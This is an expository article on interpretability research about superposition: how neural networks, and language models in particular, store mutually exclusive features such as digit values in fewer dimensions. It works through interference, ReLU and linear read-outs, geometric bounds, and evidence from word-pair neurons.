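# How neural networks can pack mutually exclusive features, such as the values of a number, into few dimensions

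## Features, directions and ways of reading them back

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, whose numbers are the layer's activations. A list of m numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of m dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to find out how trained networks work, and much of their research is about which properties of the input these vectors represent, and how. They have found, most clearly in very small networks, that a vector can represent more properties than it has dimensions. Mutually exclusive properties are especially easy to pack in this way. The values of a number are a simple example, since a digit can't be both 7 and 3.

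Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, word fragments and numerals. Each token has one vector, called its residual stream, and every layer of the model adds to it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these additions to tributaries flowing into a river.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the digit is 7", but the term is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of most of the vocabulary here, considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It tentatively adopts the third. The choice makes little difference for digits.

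The working hypothesis is that each feature i has a direction, a vector wᵢ that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present. The feature's strength fᵢ is the amount of it. With n features the activations are then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

and an on-or-off feature contributes either its whole direction or nothing. There is a practical reason to expect this format. Layers mostly multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step, by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction (multiply matching entries, then sum). Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who make this argument in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), called the direct evidence slim at the time.

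In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) gave the language model Llama-3-8B arithmetic problems with three-digit answers. To find the direction for "the hundreds digit is 7", Yan took the average activations over answers with that digit and subtracted the average over answers without it. Such directions can be used to change the model's answer. For example, subtracting the direction for "the tens digit is 2" and adding the one for "the tens digit is 5" turns 423 into 453. However, a tens-digit direction learned from answers in the four hundreds mostly fails on answers in other hundreds unless a suitable rotation corrects it. The simple sum above is therefore a good description within one context but a rougher one across contexts.

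In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, separates two claims that the paper's definition had confused. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and grow by scaling, and Olah regards only this one as fundamental. The value of a digit could therefore be a single feature spread over several dimensions, rather than ten features with a direction each.

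### Five directions in a plane

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more than m features in that space, so some of their directions overlap.

A network can represent n = 5 features in m = 2 dimensions with directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have length 1. The overlap is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

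Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so that h = w₁. Testing for feature 2 with the dot product w₂·h gives 0.31, although feature 2 is absent. This false signal is called interference. If strengths are never negative, a negative signal is easy to dismiss, but a positive one looks as if the feature is weakly present. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. Interference from several features can also add up. If features 2 and 5 (the two neighbours of feature 1) are both present at strength 1, their sum points exactly along w₁ and has length 0.62. The activations are the same as if feature 1 were present alone at strength 0.62, so no read-out can tell the two cases apart if strengths can vary.

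*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower limit on the overlap among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, the limit is 7.5. The pentagon attains it, so rearranging the five arrows cannot lower this total.

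Overlap between feature directions is weak evidence that a network has preserved the features, since a network could also overlap directions and lose the information. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore use the term "superposition" only when some read-out recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

### One value at a time

Features are mutually exclusive when at most one of them is present at a given place. For example, "the digit is 7" and "the digit is 3" can't both be true of the same digit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of the phrases "social security" and "prime factors", which can't both occur at the same position in a text.

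Features that are mutually exclusive at a single token can occur together in a longer stretch of text. A paragraph may contain a dozen numbers, for example, even though each token holds only one. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on blocks of twenty lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, recording only which words each block contained. In those blocks, January appears more often with February and December than with August. The months therefore occur together as features of a block, although no single word names two of them.

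The range of values a single token can represent depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that Qwen models and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models have one token for every number of up to three digits. The number 365 is therefore three tokens with ten possible values each in the first group, but one token with about a thousand possible values in the second. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that Gemma, like the first group, uses two tokens for two-digit numbers.

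One vector can also carry several quantities. In Yan's sums, the vector at the last token holds the hundreds, tens and ones digits of the answer. Only values of the same quantity exclude each other, so "the tens digit is 2" rules out "the tens digit is 5" but not "the hundreds digit is 4".

A quantity with n possible values therefore becomes n on-or-off features, of which exactly one is present. Written as a list, their strengths form a one-hot vector: n entries, one of them 1 and the others 0. For the digits 0 to 9, n is 10, and the digit 7 becomes

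f = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

where the first entry stands for 0. Put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, with m rows and n columns, and the sum of directions shortens to h = Wf. For a one-hot f this product just picks out a column, so the stored vector for the digit 7 is the direction for 7 and nothing else. Language models begin in the same way. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, each token starts as a one-hot vector as long as the whole vocabulary, and a trained look-up table replaces it with a more compact vector, the token's embedding.

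The one-hot format discards order, so 7 is no nearer to 8 than to 2. It is therefore unclear whether the values of an ordered quantity should be treated as separate features. Olah proposed looking for continuity. If the vector for "midnight on Tuesday" lay between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour one continuous feature over seven separate ones.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, where the seven weekdays lie on a circle in calendar order. Adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart, but adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the vector around the circle by hand hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Weekdays in this model behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle,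 as the one-hot treatment assumes. Counts may behave differently, because the closeness of 7 and 8 matters for arithmetic.

### Three read-outs

A read-out is a rule that recovers features from the activations. It needs a reading direction vᵢ for each feature, and it is tied if it reuses the storage directions, so that vᵢ = wᵢ. The simplest read-out is a linear map, which takes the dot product as its estimate of the strength (some authors also add a constant):

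f̂ᵢ = vᵢ·h

The next one adds a constant bᵢ, the bias, and then applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Or one can forget about strengths and ask only which feature is present, by choosing the largest score:

chosen value = the i for which sᵢ = vᵢ·h + bᵢ is largest

This last rule usually comes with the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), and gives the largest score the highest probability. In the pentagon, the rules give different results from the same activations. In this example, only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and every read-out is tied.

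| Read-out | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Bias of −0.31, then ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, no bias | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The linear map reads feature 1 correctly but gives nonzero values for the four absent features. The bias and ReLU remove these false signals but also shrink the true one, because the same bias applies to every score. The shrinkage matters little for an on-or-off feature, because longer reading directions and a matching bias bring the 0.69 back to 1. But if a feature varies in strength, the bias and ReLU may also remove a weak but real signal.

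Choosing the largest score is the most forgiving rule, because only the ranking matters. Feature 1 wins with a probability of 0.43, which would rise to 0.998 if all scores were ten times as large. However, the rule always selects exactly one feature, so it can't be used to detect two features or none, or to measure how strong the winner is. This isn't a problem for a digit, which always has exactly one value.

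Language models use this rule at their output, where they must choose one token from a vocabulary far larger than the number of dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) mentions translation models with about 30,000 possible outputs and vectors of about 1,024 dimensions.

A linear map can also return the number itself, using a single reading direction v instead of a separate score for each value, so that v·h + b is close to 7 when the digit is 7. Prieto and colleagues call a representation value-coding if it allows this, and presence-coding if the largest score identifies the right value. Value-coding puts the values in order along a line, while presence-coding requires no particular geometric relation between 7 and 8.

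### The standard toy model

Elhage and colleagues joined storage and read-out in one small network, and it has become the standard toy model of the field, a toy model being a very small network trained on artificial data whose true features the experimenter knows. Its output is

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

From right to left, W compresses the n strengths into m activations, Wᵀ takes the dot product of those activations with each storage direction, and the bias and ReLU follow. This is the second read-out in its tied form. The network is an autoencoder, so its task is to reproduce its own input, which is hard only because m is smaller than n. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², weighted by each feature's importance.

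The matrix WᵀW contains the overlaps, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. If the input is a one-hot vector for value j, the output for feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ). The output for i = j is the signal, and the other outputs are the interference that remains after the bias and ReLU are applied.

Using W twice in the formula makes clear which direction represents each feature. The bias lets the network output an average value for a feature it does not store, and a negative bias removes small positive interference. Without the ReLU, the trained network kept only the m most important features. When the ReLU was included and each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged five features in two dimensions as the pentagon, one of several regular shapes that such models form.

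In those experiments, each feature was present or absent independently of the rest, with a strength between 0 and 1, so two or three features sometimes appeared together. A digit is a simpler, one-hot input, in which exactly one feature is present, always at strength 1. With one dimension per value, n dimensions are enough for n values, and the question is how small the number of dimensions, m, can be.

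## Why features that never occur together interfere less

Suppose a network stores features A and B in overlapping directions. When only A is present, part of its signal appears in B's score, and the read-out must still register B as absent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls this alternating interference. In simultaneous interference, A and B are both present and each shifts the other's score, and the read-out must distinguish two features at normal strength from, for example, A alone at double strength. Mutually exclusive features cause only alternating interference, which is much easier to deal with.

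Suppose A and B are on-or-off features with an overlap of 0.31, like neighbouring arrows in the pentagon. A's score is then 0 if neither feature is present, 0.31 if only B is, 1 if only A is, and 1.31 if both are. The correct outputs for A are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If A and B never occur together, the read-out only has to separate 0.31 from 1, which a bias and a ReLU can do. If they can occur together, the read-out also has to give the same output for 1 and 1.31, but a ReLU's output keeps rising with the score. With a bias of −0.31 and the output scaled to 1 for A alone, the output for A and B together is 1.45. Choosing the feature with the largest score also fails when both are present, because it picks only one.

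Exclusion doesn't remove alternating interference, which does more harm when features vary in strength, because a weak signal then looks like a false one. Gurnee and colleagues compare two results from toy models. Networks trained on features of varying strength tended to fit no more than five into a plane, while networks that memorised on-or-off examples fitted many more. They point out that memorised examples are also mutually exclusive, so the comparison can't show whether being on-or-off or being mutually exclusive helped, and digits have both properties.

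### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is an antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions. In one dimension the directions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads out feature 1, and ReLU(−h) reads out feature 2.

| Present | h | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
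| Feature 2 only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. The two signals cancel, so the activation is the same as if neither feature were present, and no read-out could distinguish the two cases.

If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, the case in the last row occurs with probability p². In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example of features present 1% of the time, for which the arrangement is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails on 0.01%. Shi and colleagues compare the arrangement with giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always reporting feature 2 as absent. This alternative has an expected squared error of p, against 2p² for the antipodal pair, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. They also calculate that the ReLU read-out recovers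 a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 but only 33% at p = 0.4.

If the features are exclusive, the last row, where both are present, never occurs, so the read-out is exact at every possible p. Since the two features never occur together, p can be at most 0.5. At p = 0.4, the exclusive pair fits into one dimension without error, whereas the independent pair collides on 16% of inputs.

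### Rare features and exclusive features

Much of the literature explains superposition by sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. The antipodal pair shows why sparsity helps, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a more general argument. If a feature is present with probability p, the benefit of representing it is proportional to p, because it is useful only when present. Alternating interference, which occurs when only one of two features is present, is also proportional to p, but simultaneous interference, which occurs when both are present, is proportional to p² if the features are independent. If alternating interference were the main obstacle to superposition, making features rarer would change nothing, since the interference and the benefit would shrink together. But toy models use more superposition as p falls, which suggests that simultaneous interference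 is the main obstacle. On this view, sparsity helps mostly because it makes features rarely occur together, which approximates mutual exclusivity.

Sparse independent features imitate mutually exclusive ones poorly when there are many of them, even if the average number present and the amount of information are similar. With 1,000 independent features, each present with probability 0.001, one is present on average, as with a quantity that takes one of 1,000 equally likely values. Each independent feature carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, or about 0.0114, so all 1,000 carry about 11.4 bits. The exclusive values carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

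| | 1,000 independent features | 1,000 exclusive values |
|---|---|---|
| Information per input | 11.4 bits | 10 bits |
| Inputs with no feature present | 37% | 0% |
| Inputs with exactly one | 37% | 100% |
| Inputs with two or more | 26% | 0% |

Any given pair of the independent features occurs together on only one in a million inputs. But there are 499,500 pairs, so two or more features occur together on about a quarter of inputs.

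Mutual exclusion helps most when the network packs the features tightly. With 500 dimensions, the network could store the independent features as 500 antipodal pairs. Errors could then occur only when both features in a pair were present, which happens on just 0.05% of inputs, so making the features mutually exclusive would bring almost no benefit. With half a dozen dimensions, nearly every direction overlaps nearly every other, so errors are possible on most of the 26% of inputs that contain several features.

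Independent features collide less often when they are rarer, but to cut collisions from 26% of inputs to about 1%, each feature would have to be present with a probability of about 0.00015. Then 86% of inputs would contain no feature at all. Mutually exclusive features never collide, even when they are common. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common, each is present a tenth of the time and no two occur together, whereas ten independent features with that frequency would collide on 26% of inputs.

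Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Mutual exclusion holds within some groups of features but not between them, a distinction that sparsity does not capture. They trained the standard toy model to store forty features, in two groups of twenty, in twelve dimensions. For each group, the input contained one randomly chosen feature 75% of the time and none otherwise, independently of the other group. Each feature was therefore present on 3.75% of inputs. Two features from the same group never occurred together, while any given pair from different groups occurred together on 0.14% of inputs.

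After training, directions from the same group overlapped, and directions from different groups were at right angles. Each group occupied five dimensions of its own, and the network left about 6% of the variance unexplained. All forty features were equally rare, so rarity can't explain which of them shared dimensions. Feature strengths varied between 0 and 1, which made the task harder than storing two digits.

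### Why a linear read-out gains almost nothing

So far a ReLU has done the reading. With a purely linear read-out, exclusion saves a single dimension, however many values there are.

The argument uses the covariance matrix, an n-by-n table that records how much each feature's strength varies and how each pair of strengths varies together. Its eigenvectors, also called principal components, are patterns of strengths that vary independently, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern. Prieto and colleagues recall the classical result that the best linear autoencoder with m dimensions keeps the m components with the largest eigenvalues and loses the rest. A linear read-out can therefore do well only if a few components account for most of the variance.

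For a one-hot vector with n equally likely values, each strength has mean 1/n. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are 1/n − 1/n² and all the others are −1/n², or in matrix form

Σ = (1/n)(I − (1/n)J)

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Take any list of n numbers that add up to zero. J turns it into zeros, so Σ just multiplies it by 1/n. Such lists fill n − 1 dimensions, which gives n − 1 equal eigenvalues of 1/n. The remaining eigenvector is the list of all ones. Its eigenvalue is zero, because the strengths always add up to 1 and their sum never varies.

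Since no component is larger than any other, it makes no difference which m of them the network keeps. The share of variance explained is

m/(n − 1)

This share is 22% for ten digits in two dimensions and 0.6% for 1,000 values in six dimensions. For 1,000 independent features of equal frequency in six dimensions, it would be m/n, which is also 0.6%. Exclusion saves one dimension because the strengths have a fixed sum, so the last can be calculated from the other n − 1. With n = 2, the network therefore needs only one dimension. If exactly one feature of an antipodal pair is always present, the linear formula (1 + h)/2 recovers feature 1 exactly. For independent features, Shi and colleagues show that no linear read-out of the antipodal pair explains more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

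A linear map does somewhat better when a few values are much more common than the others, because it can use its dimensions for the common ones. But it then loses the rare values.

Linear read-outs can do much better when features tend to occur together. If the covariance matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, a linear map loses nothing, no matter how many features there are, because the interference from related features adds to the correct signal. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on blocks of Wikipedia text, even a ReLU read-out relied on this interference. It recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in ordinary blocks, but almost nothing when the words were presented alone. Mutually exclusive values never occur together, so interference can't add to their signal in this way.

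Shi and colleagues review a theorem that seems to contradict this, but it measures error differently. Under the theorem, if only one of n features is present at a time, a single linear map can estimate every feature's strength to within an error ε, using a number of dimensions that grows only with log n/ε². The theorem limits the error of each estimate separately, while explained variance adds up the squared errors of all n estimates. If n is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the squared errors of the 999 absent features could add up to about 10. Always guessing the average strength, without looking at the activations, gives a total of only about 1.

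By the measure of explained variance, then, the linear estimates may be ten times worse than useless. Yet the score of the right value is at least 0.9 and no other score exceeds 0.1, so a threshold at 0.5 identifies the value every time. The threshold is the nonlinear step. It discards the many small errors that ruin the linear estimate, and any advantage from exclusion beyond the one saved dimension depends on a step of this kind. (A ReLU also has a limit on how many directions it can separate, which depends on how they are arranged.)

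This matters for researchers who look for features with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to read a property from a network's activations. A linear regression for "the value is 417" may explain almost none of the variance even though the network stores the value, but a classifier that compares the scores of all the values would find it.

### Word pairs in language models

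The best-known evidence that language models take advantage of exclusion comes from n-grams, which are short sequences of words or tokens, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Detecting such pairs helps a model because "social security" means something that the two words don't mean separately. A model has far more of these pairs to detect than it has neurons.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for these detectors in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words and collected short passages ending in each one. For comparison, they collected passages ending in the first word followed by a different word, or in the second word preceded by a different word. They then trained probes that could use only a few neurons from each model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately.

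Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its activity alone doesn't identify the phrase. In the model with one billion parameters, three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, some of which activated it more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. If different neurons respond to different sets of unrelated phrases, only the shared phrase gets a high total. Mutual exclusion helps because two unrelated phrases can't end at the same token and raise the total together.

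The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They also offered indirect evidence from the weights. A simple construction for packing exclusive features needs large weights and strongly negative biases, and the early layers of Pythia have both. The researchers accepted that something else could have caused this pattern.

Exclusion can't be the whole explanation, because the same study also found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single language, such as French. Language features are nearly exclusive too, since a passage is usually in one language. The difference may be that a model has to recognise French from many small clues, so the strength of the evidence varies, whereas a pair of tokens is either present or absent. Knowing the language is also useful at almost every token, which may justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

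Later research supports the claim about what early layers do. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) places the compound-word neurons within the "detokenization hypothesis" that early layers assemble word fragments and phrases into meaningful units. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces the process in twelve language models. In layer 1, a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) bring a weak signal from the preceding token to the last fragment of a word, and the MLP layer combines it with the fragment already there. The study describes this combination as a continuous transformation, which fits less well with the idea of separate on-or-off detectors.

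Researchers now dispute the claim that neurons mix unrelated features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many rarely active parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extended the word-pair test to 1,500 pairs. It compared neurons with transcoders, trained substitutes for MLP layers, and concluded that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Part of the test counted how many of the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature contain the word pair. This check is useful, but the 2023 study had warned that looking at a neuron's strongest examples can miss most of what it responds to.

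In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that superposition had not caused the mixed neurons in early models. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "neuron poles", and thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary estimate that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 study, replied that several of Cammarata's examples still looked mixed and that the definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

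This dispute is about the neurons that compute features. It matters less for the residual stream that stores them, where sharing dimensions is hard to avoid. In Nanda's example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension.

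## How many values a read-out can separate without noise

With unlimited precision, a single activation could represent any number of different values, for example with 0.417 for the number 417 and 0.418 for 418. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of distinguishable messages only if one also assumes noise or limited precision. Without noise, the limit comes from the read-out, which has to turn the activations back into n separate features with very simple operations.

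Suppose at most one feature is present. If feature j is present at strength t, the activations are h = t wⱼ. Recovery is exact if the read-out gives t for feature j and 0 for the others.

### A tied ReLU with varying strengths

The tied read-out computes feature i as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ). When feature i itself is present at strength t, its score is t|wᵢ|² + bᵢ, where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ. The output must equal t, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves the score unchanged and

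t|wᵢ|² + bᵢ = t

Both sides are straight lines in t, so if they agree at two different strengths, they agree at all of them. The direction must therefore have length 1 and the bias must be zero. A bias subtracts the same amount from a weak signal as from a strong one, and no single rescaling can correct both.

When another feature j is present, the output for feature i is ReLU(t wᵢ·wⱼ). This is zero only if wᵢ·wⱼ is zero or negative, so the two directions must be at least 90° apart. So n can be no larger than the maximum number of directions in m dimensions with every two at least 90° apart.

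At most 2m arrows fit in m dimensions if the angle between any two must be at least 90°. If every angle must be larger than 90°, so that all overlaps are strictly negative, the maximum is m + 1. Robert Rankin published both bounds in 1955, and a short proof removes one arrow at a time.

Give all the arrows length 1, pick one of them and call it w. From each of the others, subtract the part that lies along w:

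uᵢ = wᵢ − (wᵢ·w)w

The new arrows are at right angles to w, so they lie in a space with m − 1 dimensions. Their overlaps are

uᵢ·uⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ − (wᵢ·w)(wⱼ·w)

Neither wᵢ·w nor wⱼ·w is positive, so their product is zero or more, and subtracting it can't raise the overlap. The new arrows are therefore still at least 90° apart. (Their lengths have changed, but stretching them back to length 1 doesn't affect the angles.)

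This step reduces an arrow to zero only if the arrow pointed directly opposite w. At most one arrow can do that, because no two arrows point in the same direction. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two arrows, w and its opposite. After m − 1 steps only a line is left, which can hold at most two arrows, so the total is at most 2(m − 1) + 2 = 2m.

If all the overlaps are strictly negative, the new overlaps are strictly negative too. An arrow of length zero would have zero overlap with the others, so no arrow can vanish while another new arrow remains. Each step now removes one dimension and only one arrow, and the line at the end again holds at most two arrows. The total number of arrows is therefore at most (m − 1) + 2 = m + 1.

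Naszódi and Polyanskii (2019), in *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory*, prove the same bounds using the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps, G. For the second bound, they choose a number λ larger than every diagonal entry of G and form the matrix λI − G. If the overlaps between different arrows are all negative, every entry of this matrix is positive, so by a theorem of Oskar Perron its largest eigenvalue occurs just once. But G has rank at most m, because the arrows lie in m dimensions. With m + 2 arrows, G would have the eigenvalue zero at least twice, so λI − G would have its largest eigenvalue, λ, at least twice, which contradicts Perron's theorem.

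Simple arrangements reach both limits. Placing one antipodal pair on each axis gives 2m directions, so five dimensions can hold the ten digits. For example, 0 and 1 can sit at opposite ends of the first axis, and 2 and 3 at opposite ends of the second. The corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, give m + 1 directions with negative overlaps. The triangle's three directions are 120° apart, and each pair overlaps by −½. If feature 1 is present at strength t, the scores are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU removes the two negative ones. Shi and colleagues use this triangle as an example of exact recovery at every strength.

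In a plane, a triangle holds three values and two antipodal pairs hold four. The two pairs are more sensitive to noise, because when a feature on one axis is present, the two features on the other axis score exactly zero, and the slightest disturbance could make one of them positive. The absent features in a triangle score safely below zero. Mixed arrangements lie in between. In three dimensions, for example, a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it hold five values.

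Five directions in a plane are one more than the limit, so the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models are approximate codes. Fitting in the fifth feature introduces some error.

To recover each value exactly at varying strengths, a tied ReLU still needs half as many dimensions as there are values, so a number token with 1,000 possible values would need 500.

### Adding a bias when the strength is always 1

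For on-or-off features, such as those of a digit, the first condition only has to hold at t = 1. It becomes |wᵢ|² + bᵢ = 1, and the bias no longer has to be zero. When another value j is present, the read-out needs wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives

|wᵢ|² − wᵢ·wⱼ ≥ 1

Feature i must score at least 1 more when value i is present than when any other value is. Directions with narrow angles between them can meet this condition if they are long enough, because making all of them ten times as long makes these differences a hundred times as large.

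An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses this freedom to fit any number of values into two dimensions. It spaces them evenly around a circle of radius r, so neighbouring directions are 2π/n radians (360°/n) apart. The right value scores r², its two neighbours score r² cos(2π/n), and all the others score less. For the difference between r² and the neighbours' score to be exactly 1, the radius and bias must be

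r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −r² cos(2π/n)

For the twelve months, the angle is 30° and its cosine is 0.866. The squared radius is then 7.46, the radius is about 2.73, and the bias is −6.46. If the month is January, each month's score depends on its distance from January around the calendar.

| Months from January | Dot product | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.46 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.46 | 0 | 0 |
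| 2 | 3.73 | −2.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −6.46 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.73 | −10.20 | 0 |
| 5 | −6.46 | −12.93 | 0 |
| 6 | −7.46 | −13.93 | 0 |

This works for any n because a straight line can separate any one corner of a regular polygon from the rest, however many corners there are. The twelve stored vectors are the corners of such a polygon. The score for January is zero along the line through the points for December and February, positive on January's side and negative on the other, so only January's score is positive. As n grows, the radius has to grow roughly in proportion.

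If no month is present, the activations are zero, every score is −6.46 and every output is correctly 0. But the code depends heavily on the strength being 1. At a strength of 0.9, the output for January is only 0.25, and below about 0.87 it is zero. At 1.1, the output for January is 1.75, and the outputs for December and February are each 0.65 when they should be 0.

Two dimensions are also the minimum for three or more values. In one dimension, the stored vectors are plain numbers, and of any three different numbers, either one is zero or two have the same sign. A value stored as zero gets the same score whatever is present. If two numbers have the same sign, let x be the one nearer to zero and y the other. The score for the value stored as x is x² plus the bias when that value is present, and xy plus the bias when the value stored as y is present. Since xy is larger than x², the value stored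 as x scores higher when the other value is present than when it is present itself.

Gurnee and colleagues relied on this construction when they drew indirect evidence from Pythia's weights. They note that it applies most directly to the residual stream. The code stores the values in few dimensions, but each value still needs its own ReLU to be read out.

The construction also helps to separate the effect of features being on-or-off from that of their being mutually exclusive, which the comparison of toy models could not do. With a tied ReLU, a plane can hold at most four mutually exclusive features exactly if their strengths vary, but any number if an active feature always has strength 1. For this read-out, being on-or-off therefore makes a large difference even when the features are already mutually exclusive.

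### Reading with different directions

With varying strengths, the bias failed because it stayed the same while the signal grew and shrank. The network can solve this problem by storing the strength as a third activation and using it as an adjustable threshold. This requires reading directions vᵢ that differ from the storage directions wᵢ. With θᵢ = 2πi/n as the position of value i on the circle, they are

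wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1)

vᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, −cos(2π/n)) / (1 − cos(2π/n))

If value j is present at strength t, the score for value i is

vᵢ·h = t (cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − cos(2π/n)) / (1 − cos(2π/n))

This is t for the right value, 0 for its two neighbours and negative for all the others, so a ReLU without bias recovers the feature exactly. The third activation equals t whichever value is present, so the threshold scales with t. If January is present at half strength, for example, the read-out gives 0.5 for January and 0 for every other month. A tied read-out can't do this, because the third entry has to be positive for storing and negative for reading.

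*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this exchange. The search systems it covers represent queries and documents as vectors and return the documents whose dot product with the query exceeds a threshold. One extra dimension can always replace the threshold, so that relevant documents score above zero and the rest score below.

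They also review a construction by Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl from 1985, which uses polynomials instead of a circle. For whole numbers it can take a very simple form. Store the number j as (1, j, j²) and read the number i with (1 − i², 2i, −1). The score is then

(1 − i²) + 2ij − j² = 1 − (i − j)²

The score is 1 for the right number and 0 for the numbers next to it. Further away it falls to −3, −8, −15 and so on. A strength of t multiplies all these scores by t. This code needs no sines or cosines, and it keeps the numbers in order along a parabola.

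The circular version is useful in classifiers that label documents or images. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2024) designed an output layer that guarantees certain combinations of labels remain possible, using fixed weights taken from the Fourier transform. If at most one label is active, three columns of weights are enough: a constant, a cosine and a sine. These are the three entries of wᵢ above, up to scale.

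Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, show that a read-out based on the sign of each score needs at least three dimensions. The required signs form a table with a row for each stored value and a column for each feature, with a plus where the score should be positive and a minus where it should be negative. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which some choice of storage and reading directions gives all the right signs. For one-hot features, the table has plus signs on the diagonal and minus signs everywhere else. They prove that its sign rank is exactly 3 whenever n is at least 4.

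Two dimensions are too few for four values. Each value's reading direction splits the plane along a line through the origin, with positive scores on one side and negative scores on the other. The four lines cut the plane into eight sectors, and moving from one sector to the next changes the sign of one score. The first value needs the signs + − − − and the second needs − + − −. These differ in two places, as do the signs for any other two values, so any two stored vectors must lie exactly two sectors apart. Four values would therefore need four sectors that are all two apart from each other, but a ring of eight sectors doesn't contain even three.

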